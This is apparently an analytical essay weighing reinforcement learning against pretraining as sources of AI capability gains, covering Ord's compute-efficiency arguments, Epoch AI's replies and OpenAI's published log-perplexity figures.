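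*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) draws a general argument from this history. David Silver led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of RL. They think imitation can make a model competent at many things but probably not superhuman at most important ones. One reason is that developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the text good enough to improve a strong model. Another is that no corpus contains discoveries people haven't made yet, such as new theorems. They also think human grading limits what a model can learn, because an expert who scores an agent's plan without trying it will mark down a good strategy that the expert doesn't understand, and the agent will learn to avoid it.

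Silver and Sutton propose that agents learn mainly from data they generate themselves, because that data gets harder as the agent improves. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs in a formal language that software can check. It started with about 100,000 proofs by human mathematicians, generated 100 million more through RL, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They also argue that a model trained on the reasoning of 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem by spirits, and that imitating more of that reasoning would not correct it. People left such explanations behind by making predictions and running experiments, and Silver and Sutton want AI systems to do the same.

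Silver and Sutton admit that AlphaZero's descendants never moved from closed games to open-ended problems, and that the field turned to human text for that reason. They expect rewards based on measurements in the world to make that move possible. A fitness assistant, for example, might earn reward from a user's heart rate, sleep and step count, and adjust how much each one counts when the user is dissatisfied. This only works if the measurements track what people want and arrive often enough to learn from. The second condition is hard to meet in fields such as medicine, and Silver and Sutton expect the slowness of physical trials to hold back progress.

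Their forecast also concerns a different kind of RL from the one developers now run at scale. They want agents that learn continuously over months or years, predict the effects of their own actions, and perhaps reason in something other than human language. Silver and Sutton count DeepSeek's training as an early sign of the change, but its success with short, separate problems is only weak evidence for the rest of their programme. Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company pursuing these ideas, and *Era of Experience* (2026) puts its reported first funding round at about $1 billion.

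### The developers' bet on general skills

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Dwarkesh Patel describes the bet behind most current spending. Developers believe that training a model on millions of checkable tasks across thousands of varied environments will teach it general problem-solving skills, such as making progress for weeks on a vague assignment despite errors. Patel thinks it is an open question whether this will work, and he doubts that practice in repeatable simulations will prepare a model for work such as building a business.

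RL's share of the gains depends on whether skills learned in one environment carry over to other tasks, because environments are expensive to build. If the skills don't carry over, developers would need an environment for every kind of work, whereas if they do, a limited set of environments could also improve performance on tasks that have none.

Amodei supports the second possibility with a comparison to early pretraining. He told Patel that GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of mostly literary text, and that models of that period did not do well on other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of web pages and began to generalise. It could continue a list of house sizes and prices with a crude linear regression, which nobody had taught it to do. Amodei sees RL following the same route, from maths contests to programming and then to many other tasks. On this view, Anthropic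 doesn't build environments to cover every skill, any more than it collects text to cover every sentence.

The comparison depends on breadth having the same effect in RL as it had in pretraining. But web text covers most subjects that people write about, whereas an RL environment needs a check, and checks are easier to write for some subjects than others. The most important question is therefore whether skills transfer from tasks with a check to tasks without one. Amodei says that Anthropic already sees substantial transfer of this kind. His remaining technical doubt is about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a basic discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. If the transfer were only partial, he thinks, models would master everything checkable and some of the rest.

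In his interview with The Transcript Desk, Pachocki says he expects progress on long tasks and on vague tasks to come together. He argues that a year-long maths project has a clear test at the end, but on the first day the researcher has no test for which approach to try. A model that learns to work on such a project has to learn to judge partial progress, and people in law or medicine need the same ability when no one can score their work exactly. This would support the case for RL only if training on tasks with a distant reward teaches a model to judge the steps in between.

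Chetan Rane of Scale AI, which sells training data and environments to developers including DeepMind and Meta, is less optimistic. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), he says that more than half of his company's training work involved RL in February 2026, up from probably less than a quarter six months before. He also says that some generalisation happens but that there are "fundamental limitations". He has a commercial reason to think so, because developers would buy fewer environments if models generalised freely. The shift in Scale AI's business shows that its customers are putting more effort into RL, but not how much capability they are gaining from it.

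### Paying once for inefficient training

The optimists whom Patel describes accept the common objection that RL wastes experience, but they answer that a developer pays for training only once. A person can learn a new piece of software in an afternoon, while a model may need thousands of attempts, and Patel puts the efficiency of models in training at about a millionth of a human's. But a company has to train every new employee separately, while a developer can train a model once and run as many copies as it likes. If a developer spent $1 billion on RL and users opened 10 billion sessions with the model, the training would cost 10 cents a session.

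Amodei makes the same point about skills: "once you learn all those skills, you have them." He notes that pretraining is just as wasteful, since models learn from trillions of tokens and no human reads trillions of words. He suggests comparing training with something between human evolution and human learning. Evolution was slow too, but each person inherits a brain already prepared to learn.

On this argument, the important thing is how well a model learns within a session, from the documents and corrections it is given. Amodei estimates that a million tokens of context can hold what a person would take days or weeks to read. Pachocki told The Transcript Desk that the reason to use RL is to make models better at learning within a session. If he is right, RL produces a model that learns efficiently, even though the training itself is wasteful. The optimists add that with a long enough context,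 a model could take in the equivalent of an employee's first six months on the job without any change to its parameters.

Amortisation makes inefficient training affordable, but it doesn't show that more RL would bring more ability. It also covers only training. In *RL for LLMs*, a Stanford lecture, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown (2026) points out that a ChatGPT query without reasoning cost less than a penny, and that reasoning models also scale up the cost of answering queries. Users pay that cost again with every question, so if a developer gets better answers mainly by letting the model write more tokens, most of the cost is not one-time. The amortisation argument is strongest if RL lets a model reach the same answer in fewer tokens, as Ord found when he compared o1, o3 and GPT-5.

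The longer a model stays in use, the more sessions a developer can spread its training cost over, but o3 followed o1 within months. In the example above, a model that served 1 billion sessions before being replaced would carry $1 of training cost per session. Developers can reduce this cost by reusing environments and by training the next model on the last one's successful rollouts, but they would still have to repeat much of the RL on each new base model.

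### Better base models, more successful rollouts

RL can also gain from improvements in pretraining. Amodei wrote in his essay on DeepSeek that several companies could produce reasoning models cheaply if they started from a strong pretrained model, and he thought R1 had probably cost very little once DeepSeek had V3. In Kantrowitz's account of the shift at Scale AI, RL likewise became worthwhile for tasks such as navigating a banking website once base models were capable enough to attempt them.

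The arithmetic of rollouts explains why, since a model learns only from tasks on which its rollouts have mixed results. If it succeeds with probability $p$ and makes 16 attempts, as in DeepSeek's training, the chance of a mixed result is:

$$u(p) = 1 - p^{16} - (1-p)^{16}$$

At a success rate of 0.1%, only 1.6% of tasks produce both successes and failures. That share rises to 15% at a 1% success rate and 81% at 10%. A better base model that raised the success rate on a set of hard tasks from 1% to 10% would therefore make more than five times as many of them useful for RL with the same number of rollouts. Shen and colleagues' chess experiments are consistent with this: models with more pretraining improved faster under RL.

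The formula is symmetrical, so a stronger base model also exhausts easy tasks sooner, and developers have to keep supplying harder tasks that they can still check. They also have to keep improving the base model. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI drew 18 months of gains from GPT-4o's base model, a better base would have made the same RL more productive, and OpenAI had not yet used that source of gains.

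This argument is the hardest to turn into a forecast about shares, because the gains attributed to RL also depend on pretraining. Pachocki told The Transcript Desk that models would come to handle longer tasks even if developers did not scale up RL much, since pretraining makes them more consistent and gives them a sense of what good unfinished work looks like. Someone who expects RL to supply most future gains has to show that RL adds more to a better base model than the improvement in the base model adds by itself.

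## The case that reinforcement learning is running out of cheap gains

Toby Ord made this case most fully in three essays in September and October 2025. He accepts that RL greatly improved language models while developers spent little on it, but he doubts that this can continue at budgets as large as pretraining's. He argues that RL gives a model very little information for the compute it uses, and that scores rise only half as fast with RL compute as with inference compute, the compute a finished model uses to answer. If he is right, each further tenfold increase in RL will bring a modest gain for nearly ten times the training bill.

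### At most one bit per rollout

Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), republished by Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, makes the information argument by comparing how much a model can learn from each token in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. It measures this in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

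GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, so each token in pretraining can carry at most about 16.6 bits (log₂ 100,000). Accounting for how common each token is lowers this to about 11 bits, and the preceding text lowers it further. Ord estimates that a token carries about 3 bits of new information for most of pretraining.

Ord checks his estimate of 3 bits per token against GPT-4's size. He assumes the model has about 10¹² parameters, which can store about 3 × 10¹³ bits, and was trained on about 10¹³ tokens. That is about 3 bits of storage per token, so GPT-4 had room for the information, though it may not have kept it all. Pachocki's log-perplexity of 0.91 for GPT-4 on OpenAI's code would be 1.3 bits per token if he used natural logarithms. Ord's estimate may therefore be high for predictable text, but a factor of two makes little difference here.

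In RL, if the model succeeds at a pass-or-fail task with probability $p$, the average information in a rollout's result is:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The pass-or-fail outcome of a rollout provides the most information, one bit, when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 10% it provides 0.47 bits, and at 99% it provides 0.08. Ord notes that many practical uses need success rates above 99%, so a developer training a model for reliability gets even less information from each rollout.

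For a rollout of $T$ tokens, the advantage of pretraining per token is therefore at least:

$$\frac{3}{H(p)/T} \geq 3T$$

R1-Zero's rollouts were about 500 tokens long at the start of its training, which puts the factor at 1,500. The later DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem, and its May 2025 update used about 23,000. At Ord's round figure of 10,000 tokens, the factor is 30,000.

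For tasks that involve using a computer, Ord looked at tests by METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete. METR let o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, including the tokens it read, and o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that about a million of those tokens were output, which makes the factor 3 million. He rounds the whole range to between 1,000 and 1,000,000.

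The gap in chip time is even wider, because a chip can process an existing text all at once but has to generate a rollout one token at a time, and it spends much of that time waiting for data from its memory. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) calls RL doubly inefficient for this reason, and gives the length of many rollouts as hundreds of thousands of tokens.

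### What a bit is worth

Ord says these numbers may matter much less than they seem to, because they are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a model may fall well short of the limit in pretraining. He still thinks pretraining has the advantage. For the two methods to be equal at a million tokens per rollout, GPT-4 would have to have learned less than one bit per million tokens in pretraining. That would be about 10 million bits in all, or one bit for every 100,000 parameters.

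Developers can also get more than one bit of information from a rollout by giving partial credit. A reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though Ord doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. Rare successes don't help much. A one-in-a-million success carries about 20 bits, but the model needs about a million attempts to get one, so the average is only about 0.00002 bits per rollout.

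The most serious problem with counting bits is that they differ in value. Much of the information in web text is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board (Ord's example), but it is nearly always useful to know whether an attempt succeeded. R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts gave it at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes. At 3 bits a token, V3's corpus contained about 44 trillion bits, over 8 million times as many. Yet R1-Zero's AIME score rose fivefold during the run, whereas counting bits would have predicted almost no change.

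One reason may be that the same small decisions recur in many tasks. Hacker News commenter bogtog suggests that a single result teaches the model a little about many steps at once, such as a hundredth of a bit in each of a hundred contexts. Over many tasks, these lessons could add up to habits that generalise.

Ord attributes RL's success to the depth it gives a model in the tasks it practises, but he thinks it adds little breadth. DeepMind's early agents learned to play individual Atari games far better than people, but training on one game usually made it harder for an agent to learn another. Pretraining covers every subject people write about, so a gain on one test used to come with gains in untested areas. GPT-3 and GPT-4 had abilities that their makers discovered only after release. Ord expects fewer such surprises as RL's share of training grows.

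This prediction contradicts Amodei's claim that skills learned in RL already transfer to tasks with no way to check the outcome. Counting bits can't settle which is right. The information argument still gives reason to look for narrow gains and to expect RL to need more compute for each lesson as tasks get longer.

### Slopes on a mathematics test

The slope argument rests on measurements such as those in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which introduced o1 in September 2024. The post plotted o1's accuracy on the AIME against RL compute in one chart and inference compute in another. Both charts had logarithmic compute axes, and the points on each lay close to a straight line.

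o1's score rose from about 20% to about 80% with a hundredfold increase in inference compute, and from about 33% to about 66% with a hundredfold increase in RL compute. That is 30 points per tenfold increase for inference and 16.5 for RL. Ord treats the RL slope as half the inference slope, so he calculates that RL needs four tenfold increases, or 10,000 times as much compute, to gain the 60 points that inference gains in two.

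He checked this against the graph from o3's launch, which used a different version of the AIME. Accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over three tenfold increases in o1's training and one more for o3.

| Chart | Increase in compute | Accuracy | Points per tenfold increase | Increase needed to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, inference | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 | 100 times |
| o1, RL | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 16.5 | 4,300 times |
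| o1 and o3, RL | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 15.5 | 7,400 times |

The unrounded slopes give 4,300 and 7,400, so Ord's 10,000 is slightly high but the right order of magnitude. The o3 graph is only a partial check, because three of its four tenfold increases come from o1 again. The fourth compares two models that may also have differed in training data and methods.

The drop in tokens from o1 to o3 gives some further support. If a tenfold increase in RL compute is worth about a threefold increase in inference, it should cut the tokens needed to about a third, as it did. The same drop from o3 to GPT-5 can't count as confirmation, since Ord inferred GPT-5's RL compute from it.

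The evidence for the inference slope is broader. Scores for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet climbed at nearly the same rate on another version of the AIME, as did those of several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Ord adds that some models level off before 80% or climb more slowly. The RL slope comes from one company's models on one kind of test, but he argues that other developers' models were about as good as OpenAI's, so none of them could have been getting much better returns.

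### From 10,000 to 1,000,000

Ord then estimates how much more RL compute would match the gain from a new GPT generation. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining compute. He estimates that 1,000 times as much inference compute, or three tenfold increases, would give the same gain as one of these steps. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference to match a given gain, so it would take six, or 1,000,000 times as much RL compute.

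The calculation can be written as:

$$n = 2 \times e \times s$$

Here $n$ is the number of tenfold increases in RL compute, and 2 is the number of tenfold increases in a GPT generation. $e$ is the number of tenfold increases in inference that match one in pretraining, and $s$ is the slope for inference divided by the slope for RL. Ord uses $e = 1.5$ and $s = 2$. Because $n$ is an exponent, small errors in $e$ or $s$ greatly change the estimated increase in RL compute.

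The value of $e$ is the weakest part of the estimate. Ord cites two sources for it, a 2021 study of board games by Andy Jones and a 2023 paper by Villalobos and Atkinson. The 2023 paper, *Trading off compute in training and inference*, expects that a developer could use about 100 times less training compute by using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute, for tasks that involve step-by-step reasoning. Ord's 1,000 is the top of that range. At the bottom, $e$ is 1 and the answer drops to 10,000.

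Their evidence predates reasoning models and came from techniques such as tree search in the board game Hex and picking the best of many generated programs. They also found that each technique works only over a limited range. In Hex, the tradeoff between training and inference disappeared as play approached perfection.

A later check on language models points to the lower half of the range. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compared models on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science. To score 70%, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needed 1.6 million tokens of inference, about 14 times the 111,300 the larger model needed. Two such tenfold cuts in training compute would multiply the inference needed by about 200, compared with Ord's 1,000.

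The estimate of a million could also be too low. In an earlier Forethought essay, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord allowed that a tenfold increase in inference might be worth only half a tenfold increase in pretraining. In that case $e$ is 2 and the answer is 100 million. The evidence therefore supports a range of at least four orders of magnitude.

### Rollouts that grow during training

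A commenter on Ord's essay pointed out that the two arguments are less closely connected than he had suggested. If RL always needed 10,000 times as much compute as pretraining to learn the same amount, its curve on a logarithmic chart would shift four tenfold steps to the right but keep the same slope. The slope would be shallower only if RL became less efficient as training went on. Ord agreed and said he had meant only to link two effects that both looked very large.

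The commenter suggested three reasons RL could become less efficient during training. As the model succeeds more often, each result provides less information. The model may also overfit to its training tasks, so further training improves its test results less. Finally, its rollouts get longer. Ord worked through the effect of length using DeepSeek's figures for R1-Zero, whose rollouts grew steadily from about 500 to about 9,000 tokens over some 8,000 training steps.

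If the length of a rollout grows in proportion to the number of steps, $n$, the total compute $C$ grows with its square:

$$C \propto \sum_{i=1}^{n} i \approx \frac{n^2}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \log n = \tfrac{1}{2}\log C + \text{constant}$$

A hundredfold increase in compute then allows only ten times as many steps. If scores rise with the logarithm of the number of steps, the slope against compute is half what it would be with rollouts of constant length. The commenter generalised this to show that when rollout length grows as $n^k$, the slope falls by a factor of $k+1$.

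This could explain much of the shallow slope. By Ord's numbers, RL needs three tenfold increases in compute to match one in pretraining. Growing rollouts account for a factor of two, which reduces the three to 1.5. The commenter guessed that the true figure would settle at 1.5 to 2, partly because developers had been scaling up compute much faster than adding new tasks. As RL gets more expensive, they have more reason to invest in tasks, and the model should adapt less closely to any one set of them. At 1.5 to 2, matching the gain from 100 times as much pretraining compute would take 1,000 to 10,000 times as much RL compute.

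This explanation implies that developers could steepen the slope by training models to reach answers in fewer tokens. A model can learn to solve an AIME problem more briefly, but a task that takes a person a week needs many steps however well the model works. If developers keep moving to longer tasks, rollouts will keep growing and the slope will stay shallow.

### Epoch AI's doubts about the slope

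Epoch AI replied to Ord in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026). It agrees that for a task a model can already solve with enough inference, more inference is often a better use of compute than more RL. It thinks Ord may understate the returns to inference, because he mostly counts longer reasoning and leaves out methods such as picking the best of several attempts. Its main objection is that his evidence for the RL slope is thin, because OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and he was reading slopes from a handful of points.

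In November 2025, Ord revised his essay *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* to include a copy of the o1 charts with relative compute marked on the axes. This largely resolved the problem of the missing numbers and confirmed the hundredfold range. The small number of data points and the reliance on a single company are still problems.

Better training methods are a more serious challenge to his figure. Epoch AI points to a scaling study by Khatri and colleagues in which an improved recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, the method behind R1-Zero. That study used far less compute than OpenAI did, and OpenAI may already have had something better than GRPO in 2024. Still, OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient when RL was a tiny part of the budget, and Epoch AI thinks methods and tasks have probably improved considerably since o1 and o3.

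Doubling the RL slope would halve the number of tenfold increases needed. The effect on Ord's estimate is large:

| RL needed for a gain worth 100 times the pretraining compute | If inference trades evenly with pretraining ($e = 1$) | With Ord's exchange rate ($e = 1.5$) |
|---|---|---|
| Ord's rounded slope ($s = 2$) | 10,000 times | 1,000,000 times |
| Unrounded slope from the o1 charts ($s = 1.8$) | 4,300 times | 280,000 times |
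| RL slope twice as steep ($s = 1$) | 100 times | 1,000 times |

Nothing in the table favors the bottom row, since nobody has published a curve for a leading model trained after o3. But a forecast that rules out even one more GPT-sized gain from RL holds only if the top right-hand corner, or something close to it, is correct. The gain would be very expensive at 1,000 times, but comparable to a new generation of pretraining at 100 times.

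### The price of another tenfold increase

Whatever the slope, RL gets more expensive once it makes up a large part of the training budget. If a developer's RL compute is a fraction $r$ of its pretraining compute, ten times as much RL multiplies the total by:

$$M = \frac{1 + 10r}{1 + r}$$

| RL compute before the increase, relative to pretraining | Total training compute after it |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times |
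| 10% | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times |

The top row shows Ord's example, the step from o1 to o3. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the same step requires 450% more training compute instead of 9%. Ord estimates that developers had increased RL compute about a millionfold by autumn 2025 while at most doubling their total training compute. Another millionfold increase in RL compute would multiply the total by nearly as much. For Grok 4, he calculates, xAI would have to replace each of its 200,000 GPUs with five data centres as large as the one it used, and run them on five years of the world's electricity.

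This step holds despite the objections because it depends only on arithmetic and on RL compute having reached parity with pretraining. Better methods would raise the gain from each tenfold increase in RL, but the increase would still require 5.5 times as much total training compute. Gains could continue even as they require more compute. At the fourfold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI estimated, a developer that keeps RL and pretraining compute equal can still do ten times as much RL every 20 months.

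Ord's forecast became a little less severe between versions. In October 2025 he expected a further tenfold increase in RL to bring perhaps one more jump in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5. In November he allowed for "another jump or two" from a tenfold or hundredfold increase, after which he expected cheap RL scaling to end. He also softened his conclusion from "we may have lost" the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence to "we may be losing" it.

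With Ord's values of $e = 1.5$ and $s = 2$, a tenfold increase in pretraining gives the same gain as a thousandfold increase in RL. When the two use equal amounts of compute, scaling either one tenfold raises total compute to 5.5 times its current level, so a developer who accepted his numbers should put the extra compute into pretraining. Ord doesn't reconcile this with his view that pretraining had already stalled, for which GPT-4.5 is his main evidence. His exchange rate comes from the years when pretraining worked well, and if pretraining now returns less, RL looks less poor by comparison.

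### Longer reasoning or better reasoning

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord also argues that RL's early gains came mostly from longer answers. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its base. Using Epoch AI's data, he drew a line through the newer model's scores at different token counts. The gain from RL at equal length is how far the older model's score fell below that line at its own token count. He credited the rest of the improvement to longer reasoning, which on one test used up to 30 times as many tokens.

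| Test | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard contest problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (practice AIME problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Two Epoch AI researchers, Anson Ho and Arden Berg, had earlier attributed about half of the gain to RL. They switched off the newer model's separate reasoning and counted its remaining gain over the older model as RL's contribution. But the newer model still wrote answers about twice as long, so some of that remaining gain came from length. Ord's method corrects for the difference in length.

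If Anthropic made other improvements between the two models, the gain from RL at equal reasoning length would be even smaller than Ord found. Accuracy can't go above 100% or below zero, so fitting a straight line overstates the 92% share of the gain attributed to longer reasoning, though Ord reports that most of the gain still comes from longer reasoning when he fits curves. The larger limitation is that the comparison covers one pair of models from the start of the reasoning era. Ord says outsiders can't repeat it for later generations, because changes other than RL would inflate the apparent gain.

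How much of the gain to credit to RL also depends on the question. Before RL, the older model could not make good use of 30 times as many tokens, so without RL nearly all of the 34-point gain on MATH level 5 would be missing. RL therefore gets almost all the credit when the question is its share of capability. Ord's measure matters for cost, because a developer can spread the cost of training over many answers but pays for the extra length of every answer.

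Epoch AI agrees that RL helps with new tasks largely by letting models make use of longer outputs, but it doubts that the extra cost will last. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI puts the general trend at five- to tenfold a year. At the faster rate, the cost of a task would fall from $50,000 to $500 in two years. Epoch AI warns that the trend may slow, because very small models may never become good general agents and test scores may overstate the abilities of models that learned by imitating larger ones.

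Falling prices make existing abilities cheaper, but Ord is concerned about the cost of new ones. He estimates that a gain the size of a GPT generation takes 1,000 times as much inference, and he told a commenter that a consumer who now pays about $1 a day would have to pay $1,000. If prices fall five- to tenfold a year, that gain would become affordable at today's price after three to four years. The cost of inference would then limit the pace of progress but not stop it.

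Inference costs may also rise because models are doing larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a model that uses ten times as many tokens on a job ten times as long is no less economical, since a person would also charge ten times as much. It counts only a rise in cost relative to human labour as inference scaling. Cost increases on the three tests in Ord's comparison meet this standard, because a contest problem stays the same size however many tokens a model spends on it. On long software projects, some of the extra tokens are needed because the task is larger. Redwood Research suspects that most progress in 2025 did not depend on inference scaling in this sense, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but it illustrates the point with invented data.

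## The case that pretraining remains the source of new capability

Ord thought in late 2025 that pretraining had stalled, but outsiders could hardly check because developers kept their pretraining results secret. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published some of its results. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the log-perplexity of the company's base models back to GPT-3.5. It barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and late 2025, then fell steeply in 2026. Pachocki argues that pretraining creates a model's abilities and RL brings them out, so new kinds of ability should keep coming from better prediction. Critics use the same data to argue that most of the progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from sources other than pretraining.

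### Building an ability and bringing it out

In Pachocki's simplified account, a company builds a large computer, pretrains a model on a huge unstructured dataset, and then elicits the model's latent abilities by prompting, fine-tuning or RL. He calls the pretrained model a compressor, a term from information theory. A program can use the model's predictions to store a token in one bit if the model gave it a probability of 1/2, but needs ten bits if the probability was 1/1,024. Whatever helps predict a text, such as grammar or the logic of a program, therefore also helps compress it. Developers train the model to compress better and find out afterwards what it has learned.

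His main example is step-by-step reasoning. He writes that GPT-4 could already use it productively, which led OpenAI to train for it deliberately and build its reasoning models. On this account, the RL behind o1 strengthened an ability that pretraining had produced. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, similarly writes that pretraining supplies knowledge, post-training lets the model access it, and the harness (the software around the model that gives it tools) lets the model apply it.

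Pachocki accepts that new methods can blur the line between the stages, but he denies that elicitation is the source of surprising new abilities. If he is right, a developer that kept scaling up RL on one base model would make better and better use of what that model had learned, but would need a better base model to go much further.

He prefers log-perplexity to ordinary tests partly because each test is useful only for a limited range of models. By the time of GPT-4, models had mostly saturated the benchmarks from the GPT-2 and GPT-3 period, and it would make little sense to run GPT-2 on today's. As models improve, researchers can keep measuring log-perplexity in the same way.

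### A small example

Suppose the test text contains the line `return total / count`, which a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) splits into four tokens. Two models read the line from left to right and give these probabilities to the tokens that actually come next:

| Token | Model A | Its loss | Model B | Its loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| return | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| total | 0.20 | 1.61 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
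| / | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| count | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| **Average (log-perplexity)** | | **0.90** | | **0.76** |

The losses follow the pretraining formula, and the two models differ on one token. Model B assigns a higher probability to the function returning a total, perhaps because it uses the earlier lines better, and this alone lowers the average loss from 0.90 to 0.76.

That is nearly the whole gap between GPT-4 and the OpenAI model that Pachocki credits with breakthroughs in mathematics. A score of 0.91 over a long text means the model gave the right token a probability of about 40% on geometric average, and 0.76 means about 47%. This small difference compounds over many tokens. Over a 100-token function, the total losses differ by 15, so the better model gives the whole function a probability about 3 million times higher ($e^{15}$).

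An average also doesn't show where the improvement happened. A model could go from 0.90 to 0.76 by understanding programs better, as Model B seems to, or by learning the house style for comments and import statements. Only the first would help much with solving a new problem.

### OpenAI's figures

Pachocki's text gives rounded values for three models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave more precise values in his 4 December reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which also published Anthropic's own loss curve. An article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports the values Kaplan used for four OpenAI models. Mowshowitz also lists the chart's data points and comments on how several models compare.

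Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced that MAI-2 Base scores 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, which Microsoft used with OpenAI's permission. He said this was in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer, so the two companies' numbers are directly comparable.

| Model | Year | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's code | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
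| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | About 0.99 | Pachocki |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | About 0.91 | Pachocki |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | About 0.904 | IT之家, from Kaplan |
| o1 | 2024 | About 0.904 | IT之家, from Kaplan |
| GPT-4.5 | 2025 | 0.876 | IT之家, from Kaplan |
| o3 | 2025 | 0.902 | IT之家, from Kaplan |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | Little different from GPT-4's | Mowshowitz's reading of the chart |
| GPT-5.5 | 2026 | Similar to GPT-4.5's | Mowshowitz's reading of the chart |
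| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | In the range of 0.819 | Suleyman's comparison |
| MAI-2 Base (Microsoft) | 2026 | 0.819 | Suleyman |
| Model that OpenAI set open mathematics problems | 2026 | About 0.76 | Pachocki |

If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built GPT-4o, o1 and o3 on one base model, their near-identical scores are to be expected. The lack of improvement would then partly reflect the reused base, and would be weaker evidence of what a larger pretraining run could have achieved. GPT-4.5, which came from a much larger run, scored clearly better than its neighbours.

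METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the log-perplexity of 13 OpenAI models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The first line includes the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which accounts for most of the decline before 2026, so the decline between GPT-4 and 2026 was even slower than 0.022 a year. The fit excludes an unreleased OpenAI model that appears on the chart.

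### Levels of loss and the abilities that came with them

Pachocki matches abilities to points on the scale. GPT-2 was arguably the first model to write coherent paragraphs consistently, and GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. GPT-3.5, next on the scale, could converse fluently, and GPT-4 after it could reason step by step. OpenAI saw what he calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics at values below 0.8.

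His most striking example is mathematics. OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems for more than a year. After it upgraded to a model at about 0.76, answers to questions he and his colleagues had long thought about began to appear one after another in a single Slack thread.

He expects more transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, where the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives the right token would be about 50%. He doesn't know what these abilities will be and warns that OpenAI may not be testing for them. If the 2026 rate that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured continued, a developer at 0.76 would reach 0.70 in under five months and 0.68 in a little over six.

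Pachocki thinks the pace could increase further, because models may soon do much of the research on pretraining itself. In mathematics, models went from occasional successes to frequent ones, and he considers a similar change plausible in deep learning, where researchers have often missed simple ideas for years. He writes that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable "as soon as 2027". He doubts that alignment and monitoring work would keep up, and proposes that developers agree not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

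The comparison with mathematics is weaker than it looks. A mathematician or proof checker can verify a proof soon after a model writes it, but testing a new pretraining method requires training models with it, and methods that work in small experiments can fail in large ones. Pachocki concedes that deep learning relies more on experiment than mathematics does. Models could still speed up research a great deal by choosing better experiments, but access to chips would limit the pace.

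### Was 2026 a change of pace or a catch-up?

How much to trust the extrapolation depends on why the score fell. Pachocki attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in small part to automation, though he says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

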